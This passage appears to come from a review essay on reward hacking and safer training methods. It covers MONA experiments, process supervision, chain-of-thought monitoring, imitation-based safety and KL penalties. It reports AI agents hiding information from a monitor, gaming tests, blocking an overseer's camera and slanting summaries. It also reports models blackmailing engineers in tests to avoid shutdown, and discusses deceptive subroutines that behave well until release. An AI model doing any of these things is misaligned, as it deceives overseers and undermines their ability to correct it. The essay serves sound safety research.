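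However, the monitor may not be why the agent hid what it was doing. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality. It still passed the information on covertly instead of mentioning it. They suspect that Gemini was reluctant to bring up nationality even before this training, so the agent learned the covert method first. If so, a developer could get concealed reasoning without ever penalising open reasoning. The comparison between the two methods is still valid, because the reward for the decision made nationality worth conveying, and MONA did not let that reward reinforce the summary.

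### When the approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also used the loan task to test the rule that approval must not depend on what an action leads to. A frozen copy of Gemini, one that no longer learned, made the loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent was still training on one step at a time, but the reward hacking returned. It learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy decided by nationality without any sign that it had detected this, and the swap test confirmed the result. The frozen model was easy enough to influence that the agent didn't need a partner that had learned the same strategy.

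The original hack began as something close to a single-step hack and only later became one that coordinated two steps. The researchers tested this by giving the ordinary RL agent's summaries to a frozen decision-maker and comparing its reward with the agent's own. Early in training the two rewards were similar, so the agent was mostly writing summaries that would sway any reader. Later the agent earned much more reward than the frozen decision-maker, because it had learned to read clues in its own summaries that the frozen decision-maker missed.

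The frozen-model result matters for training on long tasks, where developers may want to calculate step scores automatically from the final outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does roughly this, using the outcome of a whole attempt to estimate how much each action contributed. This may well make training more efficient, but it makes every step's score depend on the final result again.

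### A camera that the agent can block

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, has no language model. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole.

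Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon from one step to the full 50-step episode because the game was so small. The agent did what they wanted with good approval and a one-step horizon, but it became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew.

They then added random noise to the approval to represent an overseer with poor foresight. The agent now needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that was long enough for good performance and too short for the hack. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to get anything done. But it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval, so a bad overseer can be worse for safety than none.

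The safe range of horizons also depended on how hard the hack was. In another version of the game, the boxes were partly see-through, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

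In the next experiment, the agent began with a policy that always hacked. MONA can reduce hacking by steering an agent away from discovering a hack or by not reinforcing a hack it has discovered, and only the second helps when the agent already hacks. MONA removed the hacking and taught the agent the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training a new agent took. Farquhar and colleagues show the best of three runs and report that the other two looked similar.

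The approval in these experiments was unusually well informed. The researchers solved a corrected version of the game, in which a second box subtracts a point, and calculated the approval from that solution. An overseer who knows that much could have corrected the reward instead, and Ngo made a similar point about the boat race. The unlearning result therefore doesn't show that MONA would remove a hack whose first step looks fine to the overseer, as the trivial tests did in the coding task.

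### Heath's extension

Heath, an independent researcher, used this same game in the test of learned approval he published in March 2026. The table shows his best run beside the original results.

| Training | Training steps | Hacked | Did the intended task | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | about 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
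| MONA, best learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. They confirm that the published contrast is in the data, but they do not independently replicate the training runs. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best move for every position without training a neural network.

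The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety, given how little the agent had learned. An ordinary RL agent might not have learned to hack after the same 1,536 steps either. The learned approvers were also very simple classifiers, and most of the settings had only one run. Heath expects that longer training could bring back the agent's ability, the hacking or both. His experiment mainly shows that people can now run this test cheaply, and that the excellent results under exact approval may not carry over to the approximate approval a real overseer would give.

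### The auction that showed no difference

Farquhar and colleagues also report an unsuccessful experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a limit on what it could pay, and its reward was the gap between that limit and the winning price. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so both could gain by taking turns, with one winning for almost nothing while the other held back.

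The researchers expected ordinary RL agents, which learned from the whole series of auctions, to discover this collusion, and MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to keep competing. The MONA agents did compete, but the ordinary RL agents eventually did too. The ordinary RL agents tried several ways of colluding, some quite open, and their rewards jumped when they did, but they always drifted back to bidding up to their limits.

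MONA cannot prevent a hack that ordinary RL fails to learn, so the result doesn't count against it. Farquhar and colleagues blame the failure on the training setup, which involved two learning agents and much longer episodes than the other tasks. This slightly weakens the case for extending the findings to long tasks, because the failure came when the researchers made the setting more complicated. It also suggests that RL in 2024 was not always good enough at long tasks to find the hacks that MONA is designed to prevent. RL has improved a lot since then.

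### From two steps to hundreds

These experiments are good evidence that when a later reward makes a hack worthwhile, keeping that reward from reinforcing earlier actions can stop training from teaching the hack, even if the overseer hasn't noticed it. The coding and loan results show this in a real language model, over several runs and with the same rewards for both methods. The researchers designed the tasks to invite hacking, but that matters little for this narrow claim, because prevention can only be tested where hacking would otherwise occur.

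The same set-up makes the results weak evidence of how capable MONA agents would be. MONA produced the better programmer because the model had been prompted to perform badly and ordinary RL had a loophole to exploit. With good tests from the start, ordinary RL might have done as well or better. The prompt also makes it hard to tell how much the MONA agent learned about programming and how much it only learned to ignore the instruction.

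The biggest gap between these tests and the long software tasks described earlier is length. In a two-step task, the overseer has to forecast the value of only one early action. In a long software task, an agent may take hundreds of actions, and the value of opening one file or renaming one function can be very hard to judge. The grid game has longer episodes, but its overseer had the solution. None of the three settings combined a long task, a capable language model and an overseer that had to make real forecasts.

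The experiments also didn't test models that reason at length in private, as current models do. In the coding task, Gemini was instructed to give no reasoning, and in the loan task the monitor read everything the agent wrote. A reasoning model can work through a multi-stage plan before its first action, and nobody appears to have checked whether MONA works as well on such a model as it did on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

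A short horizon also leaves single-step hacks in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes chat models trained on a reward model's scores, first on single replies and then on whole conversations. In both cases the scores kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved at first and then fell. Some hacks, such as packing several questions into one reply, appeared in both cases, so shortening the horizon from a conversation to a reply would have done little to prevent them.

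Research on longer tasks has so far measured reward hacking more than it has tested short-horizon training as a remedy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among methods for dealing with deception by agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy. It leaves training over several turns to future work and suggests that hacking may be worse there.

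Researchers have the tools for a proper test of MONA. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures hacking in long coding tasks by giving agents one set of visible tests and holding back another that combines the same features as a real user would. This resembles the comparison in MONA's coding task, but on a far larger scale. Researchers could train one model on such tasks with ordinary RL and another with MONA, using an overseer that cannot see the held-out tests, and compare how much the gap between visible and held-out test scores grows for each model.

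## When does rewarding the steps differ from rewarding the result?

A short horizon stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions, but someone still has to score each action. Process supervision scores each step on whether it is sound, regardless of the result it leads to. Many systems called process supervision instead score a step by how often it leads to a correct answer, which again rewards steps for their results.

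### Ought's case for rewarding steps

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought gave a practical reason for process supervision, in addition to its worry about systems that game measures of results. Developers can't train on results until they have them, and for many important questions the results come late or never. A developer can find out within minutes whether a video kept people watching, but would have to wait decades to check a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. Ought worried that AI would become very good at tasks with fast feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations, while staying poor at policy, long-range forecasting and research on AI safety.

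People already trust a lot of work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, even though they had no track record from similar telescopes.

To supervise a long task this way, designers first have to split it into short tasks that each make sense alone. Ought's example was someone deciding whether to take iron supplements:

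1. Clarify the question: which supplement, what benefit, and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for studies that might answer it.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question, whether its subjects resemble the person asking, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Throw out every study that fails one of these tests.
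5. Summarise the studies that remain. If none do, loosen the question and search again.

Someone with a little training can check whether a paper reports a randomised trial without knowing whether iron helped the participants, so the score for that step depends only on the paper. If a developer trained the whole system on users' ratings of its advice, a step that dropped discouraging studies without telling users could score higher than one that kept them. The system can also split the task into steps itself, because people can judge a proposed split like any other piece of work.

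Ought acknowledged that this approach has a weakness, because training a whole system on one measure of success will almost always improve that measure. The system's parts then no longer have separate meanings that people can check. Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems and abandoned them because training the whole system worked better. Ought thought outcome-based training would be hard to leave once developers had built around it, so it wanted them to learn process supervision early. It could accept small amounts of outcome-based training in systems that were otherwise process-based.

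### The first two experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task. The DeepMind researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on school maths problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the written solutions behind right answers for faulty steps.

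One problem was to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. The answer is right, so this solution gets full reward when only the result is rewarded.

The models wrote 96 solutions for each test problem. The researchers picked one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model.

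| Training | How they picked a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on step scores | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
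| Imitation, then RL on scores from a reward model trained on answers | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Rewarding results gave nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions and needed far less human input, but its reasoning was worse. The figures for faulty steps are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both checkers had to object to a step and 31.7% if only one did, so the small gap between the last two rows isn't meaningful.

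The last row is surprising, because its reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They also warned that the result might be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely helps. By contrast, an assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction might do well by steering them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

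People labelled only 1,560 solutions for this experiment, with 9,856 steps in total. When the researchers trained with RL on step scores, they treated each step as its own episode, so this was also an early case of short-horizon training.

OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used competition maths and models built on GPT-4. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and most of the labels come from a phase in which they stopped at the first negative step.

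A process reward model, which scores individual steps, learned to predict these labels. Its score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and changing one of them to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.17.

Lightman and colleagues had one model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose among them. With a process reward model they solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above the share they solved with a reward model trained on final answers. On recent science and maths exams, they solved 72.9% with the process reward model and 63.8% with the other. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of the labellers. Training on step labels gave better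 results at every amount of data. The researchers attribute this to step labels showing where a solution went wrong, rather than only that it did.

Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Their experiment doesn't fully support that claim. They didn't use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test whether a model would learn to exploit the step scores. They also measured success by final answers alone. And the step labels weren't fully independent of results, because labellers could see the correct answer and mostly received solutions that had failed to reach it.

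### When the label for a step comes from the answer

Labels from people are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to produce them automatically. The standard method comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. To label a step, a model finishes the solution from that point several times, and a program compares the final answers with the answer key. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and measure it in two ways:

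soft label = number of completions that reach the right answer ÷ number of completions

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64. One solution starts by striking out the 6 in each number, which leaves 1/4. The method is invalid, but the answer happens to be right. Another solution starts by dividing both numbers by 2. A model then completes each solution eight times from its first step. All eight completions of the first solution give the right answer, because no work remains. The second solution still needs some arithmetic, and the model gets it wrong in two of the eight completions.

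| Opening step | Is it sound? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out the 6s to get 1/4 | No | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Divide both numbers by 2 to get 8/32 | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |

The soft label is higher for the nonsense step than for the valid one, and the hard label is the same for both. A person judging the steps would have given the nonsense step 0 and the valid one 1. A model trained on these soft labels would learn to strike out matching digits, at least until its training included enough fractions where that fails.

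The same thing could happen with a hack. If a coding agent writes a few lines that recognise the visible tests and return the expected results, every continuation passes, so the step gets a perfect label. The agent gets feedback at every step, but that feedback still depends on the result. In MONA's terms, the overseer is letting the agent finish the task and basing approval on the outcome.

Rewarding the steps can make training more efficient. Wang and colleagues used their step scores to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, and its accuracy on competition maths rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using a reward model for whole solutions. They knew that their hard labels, which mark a step correct if any completion from it reaches the right answer, were noisy. When they checked 160 steps of school maths by hand, these labels were right 86% of the time with four completions per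 step and less often with more, apparently because extra attempts gave a bad step more chances to lead to the right answer by luck. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) made labelling more efficient by testing a solution at its midpoint and then searching only the half that contained the error. It kept the same rule for marking a step correct.

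On harder problems the labels look much worse. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares three kinds of labels by training the same model on each. Each trained model got a score out of 100 for how well it found the first faulty step in a solution and passed solutions that were sound. The model trained on 264,000 examples with human labels scored 56.5. With 860,000 examples, the model scored 46.5 when the labels came from an AI judge that read each step, and 40.1 when they came from completions.

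Solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning matter most for safety, because they are the only cases where process and outcome supervision disagree. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the faulty step in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% when trained on the human labels from PRM800K. Both results are poor, but the first is so low that using the model as a grader would provide almost no process supervision in these cases.

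The usual test of process reward models doesn't reveal this failure. Researchers have a model write several solutions, let the reward model choose one, and check the final answer. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test, the order reversed: labels from completions led to a score of 65.9% and human labels to 64.9%. Neither beat a simple majority vote. They think developers pushed their reward models towards judging answers by tuning them to this test. In four published process reward models, the last step, which usually contains the answer, scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions.

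Zhang and colleagues responded by keeping only the examples where the completions and the AI judge agreed on where the error was. That left about 40% of the data and helped a good deal. This filter would remove the 16/64 solution, because the completions show no error in it but a competent judge would find one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead tells a judge to decide whether a step is correct even if later reasoning reaches the right answer, and to look for later corrections of that step. These checks matter more as models improve, because a model that catches its own mistakes will reach the right answer from many bad steps, which will then be labelled correct.

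Human labels also have limits. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that "correct" has no clear meaning after the first mistake, since a later step may apply the right method to a wrong number. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on steps up to and including the first mistake.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards, and how graders came back

Early in the development of R1, DeepSeek tried process reward models, which are learned graders of intermediate steps, and gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, lists the company's reasons. DeepSeek found that general reasoning is hard to divide into small steps and that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct. It also said that using a learned grader of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires repeated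 retraining. DeepSeek had the same concerns about reward hacking and retraining with learned graders of final answers, and in *DeepSeek-R1* it used neither kind of grader for maths, code and logic.

Hacking is a real difficulty for Ought's argument, because a system rewarded for its steps can still learn what fools the grader. DeepSeek also ran into this problem with a reward based on human-style preferences, and used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage because longer use could lead to hacking. Some hacks are more dangerous than others, though, and a model that has learned to write persuasive bad algebra is less worrying than one that has learned to tamper with sensors.

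By November 2025 DeepSeek was again training against a learned grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a model that could prove theorems, a task that often has no final number to check. Mathematicians scored sample proofs against a rubric: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A second model, the verifier, learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score.

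Training rewarded the verifier only for its score, so it could correctly mark a bad proof 0, invent the reasons and still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues added another model to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. Its reward weighted the verifier's score for the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy of the model's self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the model rated it worthless, but earned nothing if the model rated it perfect. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam,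 an undergraduate contest. Mathematicians checked these proofs.

This partly answers DeepSeek's earlier objections. At least for proofs, developers can keep a learned verifier useful during large-scale RL if they keep retraining it and check the reasons it gives. But the verifier gives one score to a whole proof, so it doesn't solve the problem of defining a step. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step-level labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

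Whether rewarding an agent's steps differs from rewarding its result depends on what the grader checks. A rubric for a software task might give credit for reading the relevant files before editing them, or for a finished program that works. The step-level methods for agents described earlier, *SWE-MILE* and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, both use the final result.

| Where the score comes from | Task | Is it independent of the result? |
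|---|---|---|
| People label each step | Competition maths | Mostly, though labellers saw the correct answer |
| Completions from each step | Maths | No |
| Completions and an AI judge that must agree | Maths | Partly |
| Answer checks and test programs, as in R1 | Maths and code | No |
| A learned verifier with a rubric | Proofs | Yes, there is no answer key |
| Labels based on a formal proof checker | Proofs | Yes |
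| Credit for single actions, based partly or wholly on the outcome | Agent tasks | No |

Proofs are an unusually favourable case for process supervision, because a proof consists entirely of its steps. If every step is sound and nothing is missing, the result is good by definition. But a business can lose money by taking sensible steps and make money by taking dishonest ones, so the success with proofs gives little evidence about whether process supervision could compete on tasks like running a business.

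### Karnofsky's version and Byrnes's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, favoured a version in which nobody has to understand the system's reasoning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first misunderstood it, and after a long exchange with Karnofsky he explained it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). The agent works in a cycle:

1. It thinks in a sealed environment, with no internet access and nobody to talk to. It may use a saved copy of the web.
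2. It proposes one step in the outside world, such as sending a particular email.
3. Now and then, an auditor freezes the process and judges the proposal before anything happens. This judgement is the only training signal, and it affects only the thinking since the previous step.
4. Otherwise a simple program carries out the step, and the agent goes back to thinking.

Under Karnofsky's scheme, the agent may think for five hours in a way that no human can follow. The safety comes from preventing it from affecting anything important while it thinks, and from never reinforcing a step because of what the step caused. Suppose the agent asks for more computing power than its task needs, nobody notices, and the extra power makes the project succeed. Ordinary RL would reinforce the request, but Karnofsky's scheme would do so only if an auditor had approved of it beforehand.

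Byrnes agreed that this would stop training from gradually building up unnoticed power-seeking. He also agreed that the agent would learn to make its proposals look better than they are, and that this was much less bad than learning to escape.

Byrnes was less convinced about the agent's goals. Hours of useful thinking require planning, setting subgoals and predicting what the auditor will like. Because auditors care about consequences, the agent has to predict those too, and it may come to want some of them. Wanting a project to turn out a certain way would usually help the agent pass the next audit, so training would strengthen that desire. If the agent later finds a way to get what it wants without the auditor, correction comes too late. Karnofsky thought this noticeably less likely than trouble from reinforcing unintended results, and he took seriously the possibility that it would never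 happen. Byrnes shared some of Karnofsky's optimism, but only about a hypothetical system that had learned almost everything by imitating human text, and he did not think process supervision would make such a system much safer.

His stronger objection was that an agent trained this way cares only about how its next proposal would look to the auditor. Even a lazy employee expects to see the boss again next week, but Byrnes compares the agent to an employee who believes, with every email, that the world will end just before they press "Send" and that their boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven.

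In his example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be exactly the right question. But to train the agent to ask it, the auditor would have to pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals, which would require knowing the project almost as well as the agent does.

In another example, the agent proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules. The auditor can't tell whether the agent is really unsure, so training rewards requests that sound as if they would clear up some confusion. Those requests may have little to do with what the agent needs to learn. Byrnes thought such problems might leave a very advanced system unable to do anything significant. He allowed that the models of 2023 might perform just as well or better when rewarded for their steps, which fits the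 result that Lightman and colleagues had just reported.

Byrnes assumed that future systems would learn much as he thinks a human brain learns over a lifetime, and he said his conclusions might not apply to language models. With a language model, the auditor could be another copy of the agent that reads the full record of the project. That would weaken the aeroplane objection, although audits would take a lot of computation and the copy might share the agent's blind spots. It wouldn't help as much with the laser standard, because the record of past steps doesn't show what the agent knows. To learn that, the auditor would want to read the agent's reasoning.

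### Should training reward the reasoning that people monitor?

Reading a model's chain of thought is one of the few ways to find out what it is planning. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalised in training for writing about cheating can learn to keep cheating without writing about it. Some researchers therefore want developers to leave the chain of thought untrained, so that it remains useful as evidence. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written reasoning may not match what happens inside the network, especially where a model might have reason to deceive.

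In the original case for process supervision, Lightman and colleagues counted it as a safety advantage that the method "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". In their experiment, the written solution was the work itself, so improving the text meant improving the work. But people who monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought rely on the model having no incentive to make it look good, and rewarding the text can create that incentive. Rewarding the text may still improve the thinking where the model needs the text to do the work, as in a long calculation. However, a model can probably leave out its motives and still do the task about as well.

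Developers have mixed the two approaches. For R1, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning. But it based the safety reward on the reasoning as well, and used another reward to favour reasoning that stayed in one language. The language reward made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. It seems fairly harmless because it doesn't favour particular thoughts. The safety reward is more worrying, since a model could earn it by leaving unsafe thoughts out of its written reasoning.

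Scoring actions instead of thoughts, as Karnofsky's scheme and MONA do, removes the direct reward for acceptable-looking thoughts, but probably doesn't remove the problem completely. Approval for an action still reinforces the reasoning that led to it, which may include working out how to please the auditor, though the model then gains nothing by disguising this in its chain of thought. Agents also tend to explain their actions, and if the auditor reads the explanations, they become part of what training rewards. Byrnes expects such explanations to drift into subtle manipulation and, where auditors can't check them, outright falsehood. Because the same network writes the explanations and the private reasoning, the manipulation and falsehood might spread to the reasoning.

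A developer also has to decide what the auditor may see. An auditor who reads the agent's reasoning could judge the request for the laser standard much better, but the reward would then depend on the reasoning again. To avoid this, the developer could have the auditor score actions without seeing the reasoning, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning but has no influence on the reward. The auditor would then make more mistakes. If the developer retrains the model every time the monitor raises an alarm, and keeps the version that triggers the fewest alarms, the developer is still selecting for reasoning that looks acceptable, though more slowly.

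## How capable and how safe can a model trained mainly by imitation be?

Most of the trouble with graders comes from rewarding what they approve. Training mainly by imitation avoids much of it, because the model learns to predict text and nobody has to score its actions or reasoning. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* proposes that developers stay with this kind of training. They could still tune the model lightly with RLHF and build larger systems that call it many times, give it tools or have it reason step by step. The essay objects to what it calls open-ended RL, which aims to make a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems.

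### The case for pure language modelling

Besides the weak pressure to exceed human ability and the lack of training in planning, the essay gives three reasons to prefer language modelling:

1. A predictor has no built-in reason to become an agent.
2. A system composed of many calls to a language model does its complicated reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read.
3. RL on results makes that text less trustworthy, because training favours any tokens that lead to the right answer. Even if developers require the text to look logical, the model may learn to hide information in it for its own later use.

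The essay's weakest claim is that prediction gives a model no reason to lie strategically. It describes language models' falsehoods as naive, but models inherit some foresight from the people who wrote their training text, and they can inherit strategic lying in the same way. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that prediction training does not reward a lie more for succeeding, whereas RL on results does.

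One commenter asked why RLHF should be exempt, since it also rewards a model for something other than copying people. The author answered that planning helps a model solve complex problems but doesn't help much with writing a chunk of text that a user will like. This is plausible for single replies but less so for long conversations.

The commenter also raised a more serious objection by comparing two equally capable systems, one with a strong text generator that works most things out inside the network and one with a weaker generator that RL has taught to reason at length in text. The commenter preferred the second system because people can read more of its thinking and developers can try to keep that text honest, for instance by paraphrasing it during training to remove hidden messages. The commenter agreed that adding RL to any given model makes it riskier.

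The author replied that the comparison should not hold capability fixed. The first priority is to stay below a dangerous level of capability, and only then does it make sense to ask which method reaches a given level most safely. The author added that a pure language model can also write out its reasoning, so a developer can have visible reasoning without open-ended RL.

Which comparison matters depends on who is choosing. If a government or a group of developers can agree on a limit, avoiding RL is one way to stay under it, and the author's comparison makes sense. A single developer who has to match competitors has less freedom to choose the level. Without RL, that developer would need a much stronger base model to build an equally useful system, and anyone who later applied RL to that model would get a still more capable one.

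### Could an imitator develop goals of its own?

Cohen and Hutter begin their case for the safety of advanced imitators by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, even though training pushes it to imitate them well. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs to explain carefully how training would go so wrong.

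Cohen and Hutter answer six such accounts. In one, a model starts treating its output as a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the plot until the AI takes over. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author won't produce a plan that works.

That reply addresses extinction but not the lesser harms that people know how to commit. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Anthropic's model, Claude, did this largely because its safety training had not covered such situations, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI assistants and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the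 scenario had a name other than Claude. Human text depicts many blackmailers and rogue machines, so a model that imitates the text well will sometimes imitate those characters.

The most serious of the six objections is that a goal-directed subroutine could arise inside the imitator. To predict what people will do, a network may need to simulate their planning, or plan its own use of computation. A subroutine that pursues goals might find that controlling humanity would help achieve them. In a version that Cohen and Hutter adapt from work by Hubinger and colleagues, the subroutine predicts well during training so that training doesn't modify it, then acts on its real goal after release.

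Cohen and Hutter have three main replies. The first is that planning inside a network does nothing by itself. If the network simulates a person planning to manufacture computers, and the simulation produces a list of emails to send, the network uses the list to predict the person's next action, and nobody sends the emails. They add that the network only needs to simulate planning as humans do it, which is "a bit lazy" and doesn't involve seizing every available resource. When a developer runs the imitator as an agent, however, its predicted actions do take effect, so the only protection is that its plans resemble human ones.

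The subroutine's job is to help produce an accurate prediction, so it needs to model how its choices affect the computation it is part of. It may have a lot of information about the outside world, but it has never observed its choices affecting that world before the computation ends. Cohen and Hutter also argue that a model of the world that leaves out such effects is simpler, fits everything the subroutine has observed, and gives it no reason to attempt a takeover.

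This is plausible for a bare text predictor but less so for a chat assistant, because the training text describes how developers train and release language models, and fine-tuning teaches the assistant to speak as one. The subroutine would still have to connect those facts with its own choices, but it would have most of the information it needs. Cohen and Hutter were also more cautious about the boxed agent they designed with Vellambi, adding a penalty on memory to make the agent settle on the harmless view.

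Cohen and Hutter's last reply is that training would gradually remove a deceptive subroutine. During training, the subroutine can only approve the honest imitation that another part of the network produces, because doing anything else would lower accuracy and lead training to alter it. But a part that always approves has no effect on the output, so training can replace it with a constant or use its parameters for something better. They compare it to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music, then trains only on pictures and gradually loses its ability with music. They say this is not a "knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built and which parts share parameters.

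The reply is strongest when the subroutine contributes nothing to prediction. If internal planning makes predictions more accurate, training will preserve it, and Cohen and Hutter must then rely on their argument about beliefs. Their case therefore depends heavily on whether useful planning inside an imitator stays confined to the next prediction. They have good reasons to expect this, but no experiments on advanced imitators to confirm it.

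### Allowing RL but penalising distance from the base model

A common compromise is to use RL but charge the model for departing from the base model, or from a lightly tuned version of it. The usual charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models behave. It takes the things the new model does, compares how likely each one is under the new model and the base model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then maximises

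average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that the best possible result is

new probability of a reply ∝ base probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". RL with this penalty reweights what the base model might already have written. Suppose the base model gives a certain reply once in 1,000 times, and that reply earns one point more than every other. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives it about 0.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives it about 96% of the time.

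The penalty can be surprisingly cheap to pay. If a model always does something that the base model does once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, the charge is

ln(1 ÷ 0.001) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats

Spread over a reply of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.007 nats per token, which looks like almost no change. The penalty is the same whether the departure is starting with a joke or deleting a log file. Long episodes make this worse, because a limit of 0.007 nats per token allows 7,000 nats over a million tokens, enough for about a thousand such departures.

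Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, criticise the penalty for measuring the RL agent's distance from the base model, when developers' trust is in the people the base model imitates. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what a person would do, so it gives some probability to acts that no person would choose. RL can then train the agent to choose one of those acts often.

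The proof covers an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter explanations more weight. For each explanation of human behaviour, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Past data can't distinguish between the two. The second explanation needs a slightly longer description, and each extra bit halves its weight.

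If the extra description took only 20 bits, the twin would keep about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent could then switch to the reward-seeking behaviour for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continued. A real description would be longer, but the bound doesn't depend on how well the people behaved. More training data barely helps either, because there will always be simple events that haven't happened yet.

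This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter. An imitator without RL would act on the twin's prediction with a probability about equal to the twin's tiny weight, whereas an RL agent searches for that prediction.

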